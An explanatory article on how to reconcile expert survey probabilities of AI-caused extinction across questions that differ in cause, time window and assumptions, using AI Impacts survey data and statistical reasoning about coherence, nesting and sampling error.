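# Combining survey probabilities for one risk across questions of different scope

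## One risk, several questions: the problem and the basic rule

AI and engineered pandemics have never ended human civilisation, so researchers can't estimate these risks from past frequency. Instead, they often ask experts for their own probabilities and publish the average. The answers depend a good deal on what the question covers. A survey may ask whether a catastrophe will ever happen, whether it will happen within a century, and whether it will happen in one particular way, which produces three numbers for what looks like a single risk. The rules of probability constrain these numbers. For example, someone who gives a disaster a 10% chance this century can't consistently give it a 5% chance of ever happening. Survey answers don't always obey these rules, and then it isn't obvious how to use them.

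A question's scope consists of its outcome, the cause of that outcome, the time window and any assumed condition. The time window is the period within which the outcome must happen for the answer to be yes, and it has no end date in an "ever" question.

### The three AI Impacts questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 waves. All respondents had published at a leading AI venue in the previous year. The survey had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, when AI Impacts expanded it from two venues to six. Grace and colleagues stress that the respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, so even perfectly consistent answers would be limited evidence about the risk.

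The 2023 survey had three questions on extinction. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and name the same outcome, "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the time window.

- The general question has "future AI advances" as the cause, and no end date.
- The control question has "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, and again no end date.
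- The 100-year question goes back to "future AI advances" and adds "within the next 100 years" at the end.

"Extinction" is shorthand in all three cases, because a future in which humans survive but permanently lose their power over events also counts as a yes.

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent only one of the three versions. This is a split sample, unlike a same-respondent design, in which each person answers every version. About half of the 2023 respondents got the general question, and about a quarter got each of the others. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) explain in the paper's preprint that they set group sizes based partly on how important a question was and how much a larger sample would help.

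| Wave | Question | Respondents | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | General | 149 | – | – | 5% | – |
| 2022 | Control | 162 | – | – | 10% | – |
| 2023 | General | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% | 47% |
| 2023 | Control | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% | 51% |
| 2023 | 100-year | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% | 41% |

AI Impacts did not ask the 100-year question in 2022. The 2022 medians come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The journal article plots the 2022 means without labeling their values.

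The mean is the sum of the answers divided by their number. The median is the middle answer when they are sorted by size. Suppose five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 12% and 60%. Their mean is 16% and their median is 5%, very close to the real figures for the general question. The 60% answer raises the mean a lot but doesn't affect the median. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around the mean. For the general question it is 23 points, which is large for a mean of 16.2%. Since no answer can be below zero, much of that spread must come from very high answers.

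The medians need some care, because a median of 10% looks like twice the risk of a median of 5%. The last column of the table suggests a less dramatic reading. On the general question 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, and the median was 5%. On the control question 51% did, and the median was 10%. Moving four respondents in a hundred across the 10% line is enough to double the median, because hardly anyone answers in between: with half the general group at or below 5% and 47% at or above 10%, only about 3% can have picked a number between the two. (In one place Grace and colleagues describe the last column as the share who gave more than 10%. That can't be right for the control question, since the median would then lie above 10% too. Their abstract has "at least".)

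AI Impacts ran the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the mean answer to the general question was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The analysis covered 1,580 respondents from 19,874 invited addresses. The median has doubled since 2023 while the mean has risen by about two percentage points, as one would expect if a fairly small number of people crossed 10%.

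### Monotonicity

Two questions are nested when every case that makes the narrower one true also makes the wider one true. For example, if a magnitude 7 earthquake happens near a particular city by 2030, it has also happened by 2050, so the 2030 question is nested in the 2050 question. The reverse doesn't hold, because the earthquake might happen in 2041.

For nested questions, a wider event (W) cannot be less probable than a narrower event (N) it contains. This rule is called monotonicity, and it can be proved in two lines.

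P(W) = P(N) + P(W without N), because W happens either along with N or without it, and never both.

P(W without N) is at least 0, so P(W) is at least P(N).

In the earthquake case, "W without N" means that the city has no such earthquake through 2030 but has one between 2031 and 2050. If someone gives a 12% chance of one by 2030 and a 30% chance of one by 2050, the implied probability of W without N is 18%. If their answer for 2050 is 9% instead, the implied probability is minus 3%, which is impossible.

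A bet makes the mistake more concrete. Suppose this second person trades at their own probabilities. They pay $12 for a ticket worth $100 if the earthquake comes by 2030, and they sell, for $9, a ticket worth $100 if it comes by 2050, which leaves them $3 down. If the earthquake comes by 2030, they collect $100 and owe $100, so they stay $3 down. They also stay $3 down if it doesn't come by 2050. If it comes between those dates, say in 2041, they owe $100 and collect nothing, for a total loss of $103. They lose money whatever happens, and one can work this out without knowing any seismology.

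A set of probabilities is coherent when it follows the rules of probability, including monotonicity. Coherence is much weaker than accuracy. For a seismic zone, a person who gives 0% to both windows is coherent but probably badly wrong. If a pair is incoherent, at least one of the two numbers needs to change, but the incoherence doesn't show which one.

Monotonicity also doesn't determine the size of the gap, which can be zero. Someone who thinks AI will destroy or disempower humanity within a few decades, if it ever does, can reasonably give the same probability to "within 100 years" and to "ever".

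The rule applies to causes and severity as well as time windows. A house fire from an electrical fault is also a house fire, so naming a cause narrows a question just as an end date does. A magnitude 8 earthquake is also an earthquake of at least magnitude 7, so asking about a more severe outcome narrows a question too. Adding an assumption is different, because the probability of a flood given heavy rain can coherently exceed the plain probability of a flood. The AI Impacts survey includes a conditional question like this. Respondents were all told to assume that machines will at some point do all tasks better and more cheaply than human workers, and were then asked how good or bad the long-run impact would be. In 2023 the mean probability for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%. Because that figure depends on the assumption, it would be a mistake to treat it as a wider or narrower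 version of the three in the table.

### The number out of order

The 100-year question covers the same cause and outcome as the general question, but over a shorter window. Any event that counts under the 100-year question also counts under the general one, so the 100-year probability should be no higher. The 2023 results were consistent with this. The mean was 14.4% for the 100-year question and 16.2% for the general question, the median was 5% for both, and 41% of respondents gave at least 10% on the 100-year question, compared with 47% on the general one. AI Impacts uses the same reasoning in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods, where it says that a 5% chance within 100 years is presumably at least a 5% chance for all time.

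The control question also looks narrower than the general one. If humans fail to control advanced AI systems and this causes extinction or disempowerment, then future AI advances seem to have caused it. AI advances could also cause either outcome in other ways, for example if people deliberately used a fully controlled system to kill everyone else. So the probability for the control question should be no higher than for the general question. But its mean is 19.4%, the highest in the table and 3.2 percentage points above the mean for the general question. Its median and its share of respondents answering 10% or more are also higher. The control question had the higher median in 2022 too, though the groups were far smaller.

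No respondent contradicted themselves. A researcher who gave 20% to the control question did not answer the general one, and might have given it 30%. Still, random assignment should make the groups alike apart from chance, so one would expect their results to follow the same order as a coherent person's answers. Possible explanations for the reversed order include chance, the wording, and respondents not reading the control question as the narrower one.

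Asking the same respondents all the questions would have exposed contradictions in each person's answers, and the survey does this elsewhere. In the questions about the timing of AI milestones, half of the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. These three questions are nested, so it is easy to check one person's answers for contradictions.

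The split sample allows a clean comparison between wordings, because population, date and answer format were the same for all three extinction questions in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Comparisons across surveys are much messier. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), an audience at Harvard University answered a version of the general question. Their mean before the event was 50.5%, against 16.2% from AI researchers. Their version added a parenthetical about AI development going "unimpeded", but the paper also lists other likely reasons for the difference: a self-selected audience, a different population, answer bins instead of free numbers, and a gap of more than two years. We can't tell how many of the 34 points are due to the added words. A 2022 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues got a median of only 3% from AI experts, but for extinction alone and only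 up to 2100.

That survey has a more striking case than the extinction questions. AI Impacts asked one group when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another group when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so occupations should be fully automatable no later than tasks. In 2023 the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. Portfolio reports 2042 and 2098 for the 2024 wave. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know what explains it. They point out that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the two questions may not be properly nested.

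Whether the control question again came out above the general one in 2024 is harder to say. Portfolio gives no separate figures for the control and 100-year questions, only a mean of 18.2% for all three versions together, from 1,489 answers. (The Czech site SMARTmania also has 1,489 answers, but attaches them to a single extinction question. Portfolio's account fits better: 1,489 is 94% of the 1,580 people in the analysis, and in 2023 the three groups together made up 95%.)

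An overall mean so close to the 18.3% for the general question is little evidence that the three versions now agree, because a high group mean and a low one can mostly cancel out. In 2023, the control question's mean was 3.2 points above the general question's and the 100-year question's was 1.8 points below, yet weighting the means by group size gives 16.6% overall, only 0.4 points from the general question. If AI Impacts kept the same group proportions in 2024, the published figures would fit about 20% for the control question and 16% for the 100-year question just as well as 18% for both.

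## Checking which question really contains which

Monotonicity only applies to nested questions, and it is easy to be wrong about which questions are nested. Two questions can look like a wide one and a narrow one when each covers cases that the other leaves out. So before comparing the numbers, it helps to go through both scopes piece by piece:

1. Outcome: does every outcome that counts under the narrower question also count under the wider one?
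2. Cause: does every cause that counts under the narrower question also count under the wider one?
3. Start date: does the wider question's window open no later than the narrower one's?
4. End date: does it close no earlier?
5. Assumed conditions: do respondents have to take something for granted in one question but not in the other?
6. What respondents predict: are both answers probabilities of an event, or is one a date, a rating or a share of people?

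If the two answers are different kinds of quantity, the pair is not comparable. If the questions differ in what they assume, the pair is conditional. Otherwise, the next step is to look for a counterexample, a possible case that makes the supposedly narrower question true and the wider one false. If there is none, the pair is nested. If there are counterexamples in both directions and some cases make both questions true, the questions overlap.

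Some pairs are easy to check. AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) lists a survey in which 75 AI safety and governance researchers gave two probabilities for an existential catastrophe due to AI (extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential), one for within 50 years and one for any time. Only the end date differs, so the 50-year question is nested in the other and should get a probability no higher. The mean answers were consistent with this, at 12% for 50 years and 23% for any time. The researchers also gave a probability for an imagined world in which people from the effective altruism movement and related groups do no further work on AI safety. This question is conditional on that world, so its answer could coherently have been above or below the 23% for any time.

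It is harder to tell whether the question in the 2022 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which covered human extinction from AI by 2100, is nested in AI Impacts' 100-year question. Extinction alone is narrower than "extinction or disempowerment", and 2100 comes before 2123. But *The Economist*, which AI Impacts quotes, described the outcome in Karger's survey as fewer than 5,000 humans surviving. If 4,000 people survived and their descendants rebuilt civilisation, the answer to Karger's question would be yes, while the answer to AI Impacts' would arguably be no.

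This counterexample is too improbable to matter much. If N is the narrower event and W the wider one, P(W) can't be lower than P(N) minus the probability that N happens without W. If someone gives that a probability of 0.1%, their answer to the wider question can be at most 0.1 percentage points below their answer to the narrower one, so one can treat the two questions as nested.

Start dates are easy to overlook because a phrase like "within the next 20 years" doesn't state one, and the window starts when the survey is taken. A 2015 question about a flood within 10 years covers 2015 to 2025, while a 2025 question about a flood within 20 years covers 2025 to 2045. The second window is longer but doesn't contain the first, so the 20-year answer can be lower than the 10-year answer without contradicting it.

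### Is the control question really narrower?

AI Impacts' general and control questions differ only in the cause, which is "future AI advances" in the first and human inability to control advanced AI in the second.

On the most natural reading, any catastrophe that counts under the control question also counts under the general one. In a broad sense of "cause", one thing causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Without future AI advances, there would be no future advanced AI systems to lose control of.

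People often use "cause" more narrowly, to mean whatever they hold mainly responsible. If a pilot loses control of a new type of aircraft, investigators may attribute the crash to pilot error rather than to progress in aircraft design. Similarly, a respondent might blame a catastrophe on reckless companies or weak governments, and so count it under the control question, which names a human failing, but not under the general question. On this reading, the control question isn't nested in the general one, and a respondent can coherently give it the higher probability.

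A respondent could also take the control question as conditional: if humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is this to cause extinction or disempowerment? Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that humans lose control, a 40% chance of catastrophe if they do, and a 3% chance that AI causes a catastrophe in some other way. As AI Impacts worded the questions, this person should answer 12% to the control question (30% of 40%) and 15% to the general one (12% plus 3%). If they take the control question as conditional, they will answer 40% to it.

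The survey doesn't show how many respondents read the control question in either of these ways. The wording favours the nested reading, since both questions use "causing" and the control question has no "if". But the nesting is less certain for this pair than for the 100-year and general questions, which describe the cause in identical words and differ only in their end date.

### Comparing answers when one has an assumption

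Let A be an event and H an assumption, such as the arrival of some technology. P(A|H) is the probability of A given H. The probability of A without any assumption is then

P(A) = P(A|H)P(H) + P(A|not H)P(not H).

Suppose the chance of heavy rain this week is 20%. The chance of a flood is 30% with heavy rain and 1% without it. The overall chance of a flood is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8, or 6.8%. A respondent can therefore coherently answer 30% when asked the chance of a flood if there is heavy rain, and 6.8% when asked the overall chance of a flood.

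Surveys often supply only P(A|H), but the formula is still useful. Neither term can be negative, so P(A) must be at least P(A|H)P(H). In the flood example, this gives a floor of 6%, meaning the answer to the wider question should not be lower than that. The formula also makes P(A) a weighted average of P(A|H) and P(A|not H), so it always lies between them. P(A) can exceed P(A|H) only if the event is more likely without H than with it.

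Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, assuming that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an 80% chance that such machines will ever exist. Their probability of extinction from AI without that assumption should be at least 8%. If they also think less capable AI would have a 2% chance of causing extinction in a world without such machines, the total is 8.4%. It could only exceed 10% if they thought that world was more dangerous. AI Impacts' question about the long-run impact of machines that can do every task includes this assumption, so comparing it with the general question requires a value for P(H), the probability that the assumption holds, or at least a view on which world is more dangerous.

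*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contains a pair of questions that both include an assumption. The study, led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk about 24 risks over the five years to 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. For each risk, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", means, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy.

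The experts did this once for "business as usual" and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with mitigations. Each figure assumes its scenario happens, so neither is the overall probability of catastrophe. If these were the only possible scenarios and were equally likely, the overall probability would be about 17%. But governments might do far more than is cost-effective, or companies might drop safeguards they already have, and then the overall probability could fall outside the range from 12% to 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies, in which case the experts did not share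 the same H.

The formula works for average quantities as well as probabilities. According to Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, 69 economists forecast the share of working-age Americans who have or want a job, which is currently 61.9%. The median economist expected a 1.6 percent decrease over five years, to about 60.9%. The forecast for 2030 was 59.3% assuming a "rapid" scenario for AI. The economists gave that scenario a 14% chance on average, so the two forecasts imply about 61.2% if AI progress isn't rapid. (If the article means 1.6 percentage points, the figures are 60.3% overall and 60.5% without rapid progress.) This result is approximate because medians don't follow the formula exactly, but it shows that the two forecasts are consistent.

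### Bounds for overlapping questions

When two events overlap, adding their probabilities counts the shared cases twice. The correct sum is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The last term can't be negative, so P(A or B) is at most the sum of the two probabilities. It is also at least the larger of the two, because "A or B" happens whenever either event does. If a house has a 3% chance of fire and a 5% chance of flooding, the chance of at least one is between 5% and 8%. For any number of events, the probability of at least one is no less than the largest single probability and no more than the sum or 100%, whichever is lower.

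These bounds can get very wide when there are many events. Saeri and colleagues give business-as-usual figures for the five risks that their experts rated most severe: dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%), power centralisation (18.0%), competitive dynamics (16.6%) and false information (12.8%). The probability of a catastrophe from at least one of them is between 21.5% and 89.9%. For all 24 risks the upper bound is 100%, since 18 of them got at least 10% each, which adds up to at least 180%. If mitigations are assumed, the lower bound for all 24 falls to 12%, but the upper bound stays at 100% because every risk is still above 5% and together they add up to more than 100%.

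Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. They expect catastrophes to be correlated, so their figures should not be combined as if the risks were independent. Doing so would give 63% for the five risks above and 85% for 18 risks at exactly 10% each. In the press release on GlobeNewswire (2026), the researchers also warn against combining the figures into one, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

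The definitions overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", as Saeri and colleagues point out. If a company released that system too early because it was racing its competitors, the resulting catastrophe would also fit "competitive dynamics" and count three times in the sum. Even separate catastrophes may depend on the same thing, such as how quickly AI improves. Suppose that AI improves quickly in a quarter of possible futures and that catastrophes happen only in those futures. Then the chance of at least one catastrophe can't exceed 25%, however many risks are on the list.

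Strictly, the lower bound of 21.5% holds only if the same person or group answered all the questions. The experts rated risks only in areas they said they knew, with 120 claiming expertise in dangerous capabilities and 34 in environmental harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may be especially worried about their own area. If so, the whole panel might have given dangerous capabilities less than 21.5%, which would lower the bound.

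### A pair that looks nested

In 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed people working on long-term AI risk. According to AI Impacts, he reached about 117 people and 44 responded. They all answered two questions about the same outcome, a future drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the research question, the cause was humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, and in the intentions question, it was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

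The research question looks like the narrower one. Too little safety research would presumably cause harm through AI systems that don't do what people want, but such systems could also arise despite plenty of research. The averages fit this, with a mean of about 30% for the research question and 40% for the intentions question, and medians of 20% and 30%.

The respondents' comments suggest that the intentions question does not contain the research question. One respondent gave 73% to the research question and 70% to the intentions question, explaining that AI also poses existential risks unrelated to whether systems follow human intentions, and that some of these have technical solutions. Another gave 10% and 5%, because a massive research effort might also fix failures of coordination between people. On both views, a lack of research could lead to a catastrophe even if every AI system did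 what its owner wanted.

There are also many counterexamples in the other direction. One respondent, who gave 10% and 12%, noted that the people who build advanced AI might ignore the research's recommendations. Another gave 20% and 90% because they thought avoiding catastrophe would take a much broader effort than technical research.

So the questions overlap, and an automatic monotonicity check would wrongly flag the person who answered 73% and 70%. The bounds for overlapping events still apply, and since the same people answered both questions, the group's mean probability for at least one of the two events should be between 40% and 70%.

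### Every task and every occupation

Some questions are so similar that they seem to be about the same event. For example, AI Impacts asked one group about the automation of every task and another about the automation of every occupation. It told both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

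It is hard to find a counterexample in which machines can do every task but not every job. One might say that a job is more than its separate tasks, because someone has to coordinate them, but coordinating is a task too. In their definition of full automation, Grace and colleagues even use the word "task" for a whole occupation. So the probability for occupations should reach 50% no later than the one for tasks. In all four waves it did so decades later:

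| Wave | 50% for every task | 50% for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio and the others from Grace and colleagues. The gap is much smaller at the early end of the forecasts. In the 2023 survey, the forecast probability reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and in 2037 for occupations.

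Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for the gap. If the two questions are about the same event, the difference must come from how AI Impacts presented them. Respondents may also see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions suggest. Earlier questions may have influenced their answers about occupations. Respondents had just given dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a hard case may well have led them to give a later date for all jobs. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 wave, the researchers still found the size of the gap unclear and thought that differences in definitions and wording might contribute.

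The remaining possible explanation is that the tasks question assumes science continues undisrupted. This assumption makes the pair conditional, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much of the gap it could explain. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the probability for tasks reaches 80% by 2116 given no disruption. To bring it down to 50% without the assumption, respondents would need to put the chance of a major disruption at 37.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, or higher if machines could still reach the milestone after a disruption. Unless AI researchers are very pessimistic about the future of science, the assumption probably explains only part of the gap.

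The way a question is presented can change these dates a lot. Some of the researchers who got the tasks question in 2023 gave a probability for fixed years, and the others gave a year for fixed probabilities. The 50% point for the same event was 34 years away in the first group and 17 in the second. This makes it more plausible that wording or question order also has a large effect. The difference in format doesn't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, though, because AI Impacts used both formats for both questions.

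### Percentages that measure opinion

Some percentages in risk surveys are shares of respondents, not probabilities. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who thinks the chance is 1% might agree, and so might someone who thinks it is 60%, so we can't infer from the 36% what probability the group would have given. Rankings don't give probabilities either. The main aim of the survey that 75 safety and governance researchers answered was to find out which AI catastrophe scenarios they thought most likely, but a scenario can be the most likely on a list and still have a probability of only 2%.

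The mistake is harder to spot when respondents forecast what other people will think. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with over 300 experts. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in December 2030, choose each one as the best match for the real world. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

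The institute's report first presented these figures as the chances that experts gave to the scenarios, but they are expected shares of votes, not probabilities. A candidate with an expected 55% of the vote in an election may have a 90% chance of winning. Suppose one panelist thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. They expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 5% if it doesn't, so their expected share is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5%, or 22%. Another panelist who is sure that progress won't be rapid would also answer 22% if they expect that share of the panel to choose the rapid scenario anyway.

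A second problem was that panelists in 2030 will choose the scenario that fits best, and the rapid scenario could be the closest of the three even if several parts of its description haven't come true. After readers raised both problems, the institute changed the report. It now describes the 23% as the average expert's forecast of the share of LEAP panelists who will pick the rapid scenario as the closest match.

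## Combining answers when each person saw only one version

In 2023, 655 people answered AI Impacts' 100-year question, less than a quarter of the 2,778 respondents. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, thinks this may be why some critics believed only a handful of researchers had answered the survey's questions on extinction. In AI Impacts' October 2025 FAQ, she replies that 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions.

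Each respondent saw only one version of the question, but Grace argues that their answers can still be counted together. She argues that if some people put the risk at 5% or more over all time, others put it at 5% or more within a hundred years, and others put 5% or more on a more specific version of the problem, then we can infer that the whole group puts the general risk at 5% or more.

"Some people" is too loose here, because the conclusion would be false if one person in each group said 5% and everyone else said 0%. In her main text, Grace clearly means the median. At least half of the respondents in each of the three groups gave 5% or more, and she infers that at least half of all respondents would give 5% or more to the general question.

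### The argument premise by premise

Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

- Assignment: AI Impacts chose at random who saw which version, so the groups differ only by chance.
- Nesting: the 100-year question and the control question are both nested in the general question.
- Coherence: everyone who answered a narrower question would have given the general question a probability at least as high.

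The coherence premise is about how people would have answered a question they never saw, so the survey can't confirm it for any individual.

Nesting and coherence imply that anyone who saw a narrower question would have given the general question a probability at least as high as the one they gave. If we could replace each of those answers with the same person's answer to the general question, and leave the rest unchanged, no number would go down. The mean, the median and the share of people above any threshold would therefore rise or stay the same. So each of these, calculated from the pooled answers, is a lower bound on what it would have been if everyone had answered the general question.

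Here is a made-up example with five people:

| Person | Version seen | Answer given (A) | Answer to the general question (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | General | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 100-year | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 100-year | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | Control | 5% | 13% |
| Mean | | 8% | 10% |
| Median | | 5% | 10% |
| Share at 10% or more | | 40% | 60% |

A real survey supplies only column A. If the premises are true, the figures at the bottom of the last column are at least as high as the corresponding figures in column A, but we don't know how much higher.

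This calculation doesn't depend on random assignment. Even if AI Impacts had deliberately sent the control question to the most worried researchers, each researcher's answer would still be a lower limit on their answer to the general question. Random assignment only matters when one group is used to represent all respondents.

The coherence premise may not hold exactly. Grace and colleagues had to discard 555 of 17,793 sets of answers about AI milestones, or 3%, because the probabilities went down over time, which is impossible. Those respondents gave all their probabilities for a milestone together, but people who never see the wider question have no chance to notice a conflict, so the rate of incoherent answers could be well above 3% for the extinction questions.

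We can estimate how much incoherence the 5% claim could tolerate from another part of AI Impacts' FAQ. Grace considers a worst case for dropout, in which the least concerned 5% left the survey early and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which she reports is still 5%. So at least 55% of the pooled respondents gave 5% or more. About half of the pool saw a narrower question. Even if nobody differed in the other direction, the share would fall below 50% only if at least a tenth of that half gave 5% or more to the narrower question but would have given less than 5% to the general one.

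### A stronger floor from the same premises

Taking the highest of the three group medians as the floor for the general question makes better use of these premises than pooling does. Because AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the control group's median estimates the median that all respondents would have given to the control question. Given nesting and coherence, nobody would give the general question a lower probability than the control question, so the median for the general question should be at least as high as the control group's median. The same reasoning applies to the 100-year group, and to means and shares as well as medians.

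| 2023 | Floor from pooling | Floor from the highest group | General question asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16.6% | 19.4% | 16.2% |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| Share at 10% or more | 47% | 51% | 47% |

The control group is the highest in every row. So the premises that support "at least 5%" also support "at least 10%", but the group asked the general question directly had a median of 5%. If we accept Grace's inference in full, we have to conclude that the directly asked group came out low by chance, that the control group came out high by chance, or that a premise is false.

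The pooled floor hides this problem, because the low answers to the 100-year question largely cancel out the high answers to the control question.

The stronger floor tends to be too high because it is the highest of several noisy means. If all three questions had the same true mean, the highest mean from three groups of these sizes would still be about 0.7 points above it on average. The control group's mean is 3.2 points above the general group's, so this effect is too small to explain the gap.

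### Could the order be due to chance?

Two random groups rarely have exactly the same mean, even if they answer the same question. The standard error measures how much a group's mean would typically vary from one random sample to another. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of respondents. For the general question in 2023, the standard error is 23/√1,321, or 0.63 points, and for the control question it is 26/√661, or 1.01 points.

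The standard error of the difference is √(0.63² + 1.01²), or 1.19 points. Dividing the difference of 3.2 points by this gives a z-score of 2.7. If the two questions had the same true mean, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 0.7% of the time. If the true mean for the general question were higher, as the premises allow, a 3.2-point gap with the control question higher would be even rarer.

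| Comparison of means | Difference | Standard error | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control above general, 2023 | 3.2 points | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Control above general, 2022 | 4.8 points | 2.7 | 1.75 |
| General above 100-year, 2023 | 1.8 points | 1.1 | 1.7 |

There are three pairs of groups to compare, and this pair may attract attention only because it is out of order. A simple and cautious correction is to multiply the 0.7% by three, which gives about 2%. That is still low.

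In the 2022 survey, the mean was 15.7% for the general question (standard deviation 22.1 points) and 20.5% for the control question (standard deviation 26.2 points). The gap was larger than in 2023, but the groups were so small that chance alone would produce a gap this size about 8% of the time, so the 2022 survey is weak evidence on its own. Combining the two surveys, weighted by precision, gives a mean for the control question 3.5 points above that for the general question, with a standard error of 1.1 (z = 3.2). Chance alone would produce a gap like that less than 0.2% of the time.

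So chance is an unlikely explanation, and at least one premise is probably false for the control question. Random assignment is the premise least likely to have failed, since the survey software handled it. Skipped questions could have made the groups unequal afterwards, but even if everyone who skipped the control question would have answered 0%, about 16% of the group would need to have skipped it to raise the mean from 16.2% to 19.4%. According to Grace and colleagues, more than 90% of those who saw each question answered it. The remaining premises are nesting and coherence. Some respondents may have read the control question as something other than a part of the general one, or they may have judged the part more probable than the whole. A split sample can't distinguish between these two explanations.

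The means for the general question and the 100-year question are in the right order. A z-score of 1.7 leaves it uncertain whether the general question's mean is really higher, but monotonicity requires only that it not be lower. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thought it logically possible but far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away. If most respondents agree, the true gap should be small. The order is clearer in the share of people who gave at least 10%, which is six percentage points higher for the general question, with a z-score of about 2.5.

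### Why the medians jump from 5% to 10%

Testing the premises on the medians alone would be a mistake, because people answer in round numbers. The 2023 survey allowed free-form answers, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* notes, so respondents could have entered 6% or 8.5%, but few seem to have done so. Even the quartiles, which cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers, appear to be round. The distance between them was 19 points for the general question, 29 for the control question and 19.9 for the 100-year question. Quartiles of 1% and 20%, 1% and 30%, and 0.1% and 20% would produce exactly these distances.

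Since hardly anyone answers between 5% and 10%, the median stays at 5% until half the group answers 10% or more, and then it jumps. If exactly half of a population would answer 10% or more and nearly everyone else would answer 5% or less, two large random groups from it would have different medians about half the time, even though they answered the same question.

The control group in 2023 was close to this point. If its true share of answers at 10% or more had been 47%, as in the general group, a sample of 661 people would still have had a median of 10% about 6% of the time. In 2022, with 162 people, this would have happened about 22% of the time. Comparing the shares directly gives a z-score of about 1.7, which is weaker evidence than the comparison of means.

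The means differ more clearly because much of the gap is among the high answers. The control group had about four more people in every hundred at or above 10%. For those four alone to raise the mean by 3.2 points, each would have had to move up by 80 points, say from 5% to 85%. More plausibly, people who were already fairly worried also gave higher numbers to the control question. This fits the upper quartiles, which seem to be 30% for the control question and 20% for the general one.

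Answer bins cause a similar problem. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience at Harvard chose from ranges, and its median before the event fell in the 40–60% range. The study uses the midpoint, 50%, but the true median could be anywhere in that range.

People who aren't used to probabilities may also round to whole percentages, which leaves them no convenient way to express one in a million. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace replies that such a person would most naturally enter 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. She suspects that many of the answers of 0% and 1% do stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Correcting these would not change a median of 5% and would barely change the mean. If a fifth of respondents had entered 1% when they meant practically zero, the mean would be too high by 0.2 points.

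### The pooled results for 2022, 2023 and 2024

The pooled mean for 2023 weights each group's mean by its number of respondents:

(1,321 × 16.2% + 661 × 19.4% + 655 × 14.4%) / 2,637 = 16.6%

Portfolio's report on AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the pooled mean for 2024 directly, at 18.2%. It also reports that 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

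| Wave | Versions | Answers | Pooled mean | Mean for the general question | Pooled share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 311 | 18.2% | 15.7% | – |
| 2023 | 3 | 2,637 | 16.6% | 16.2% | 47% |
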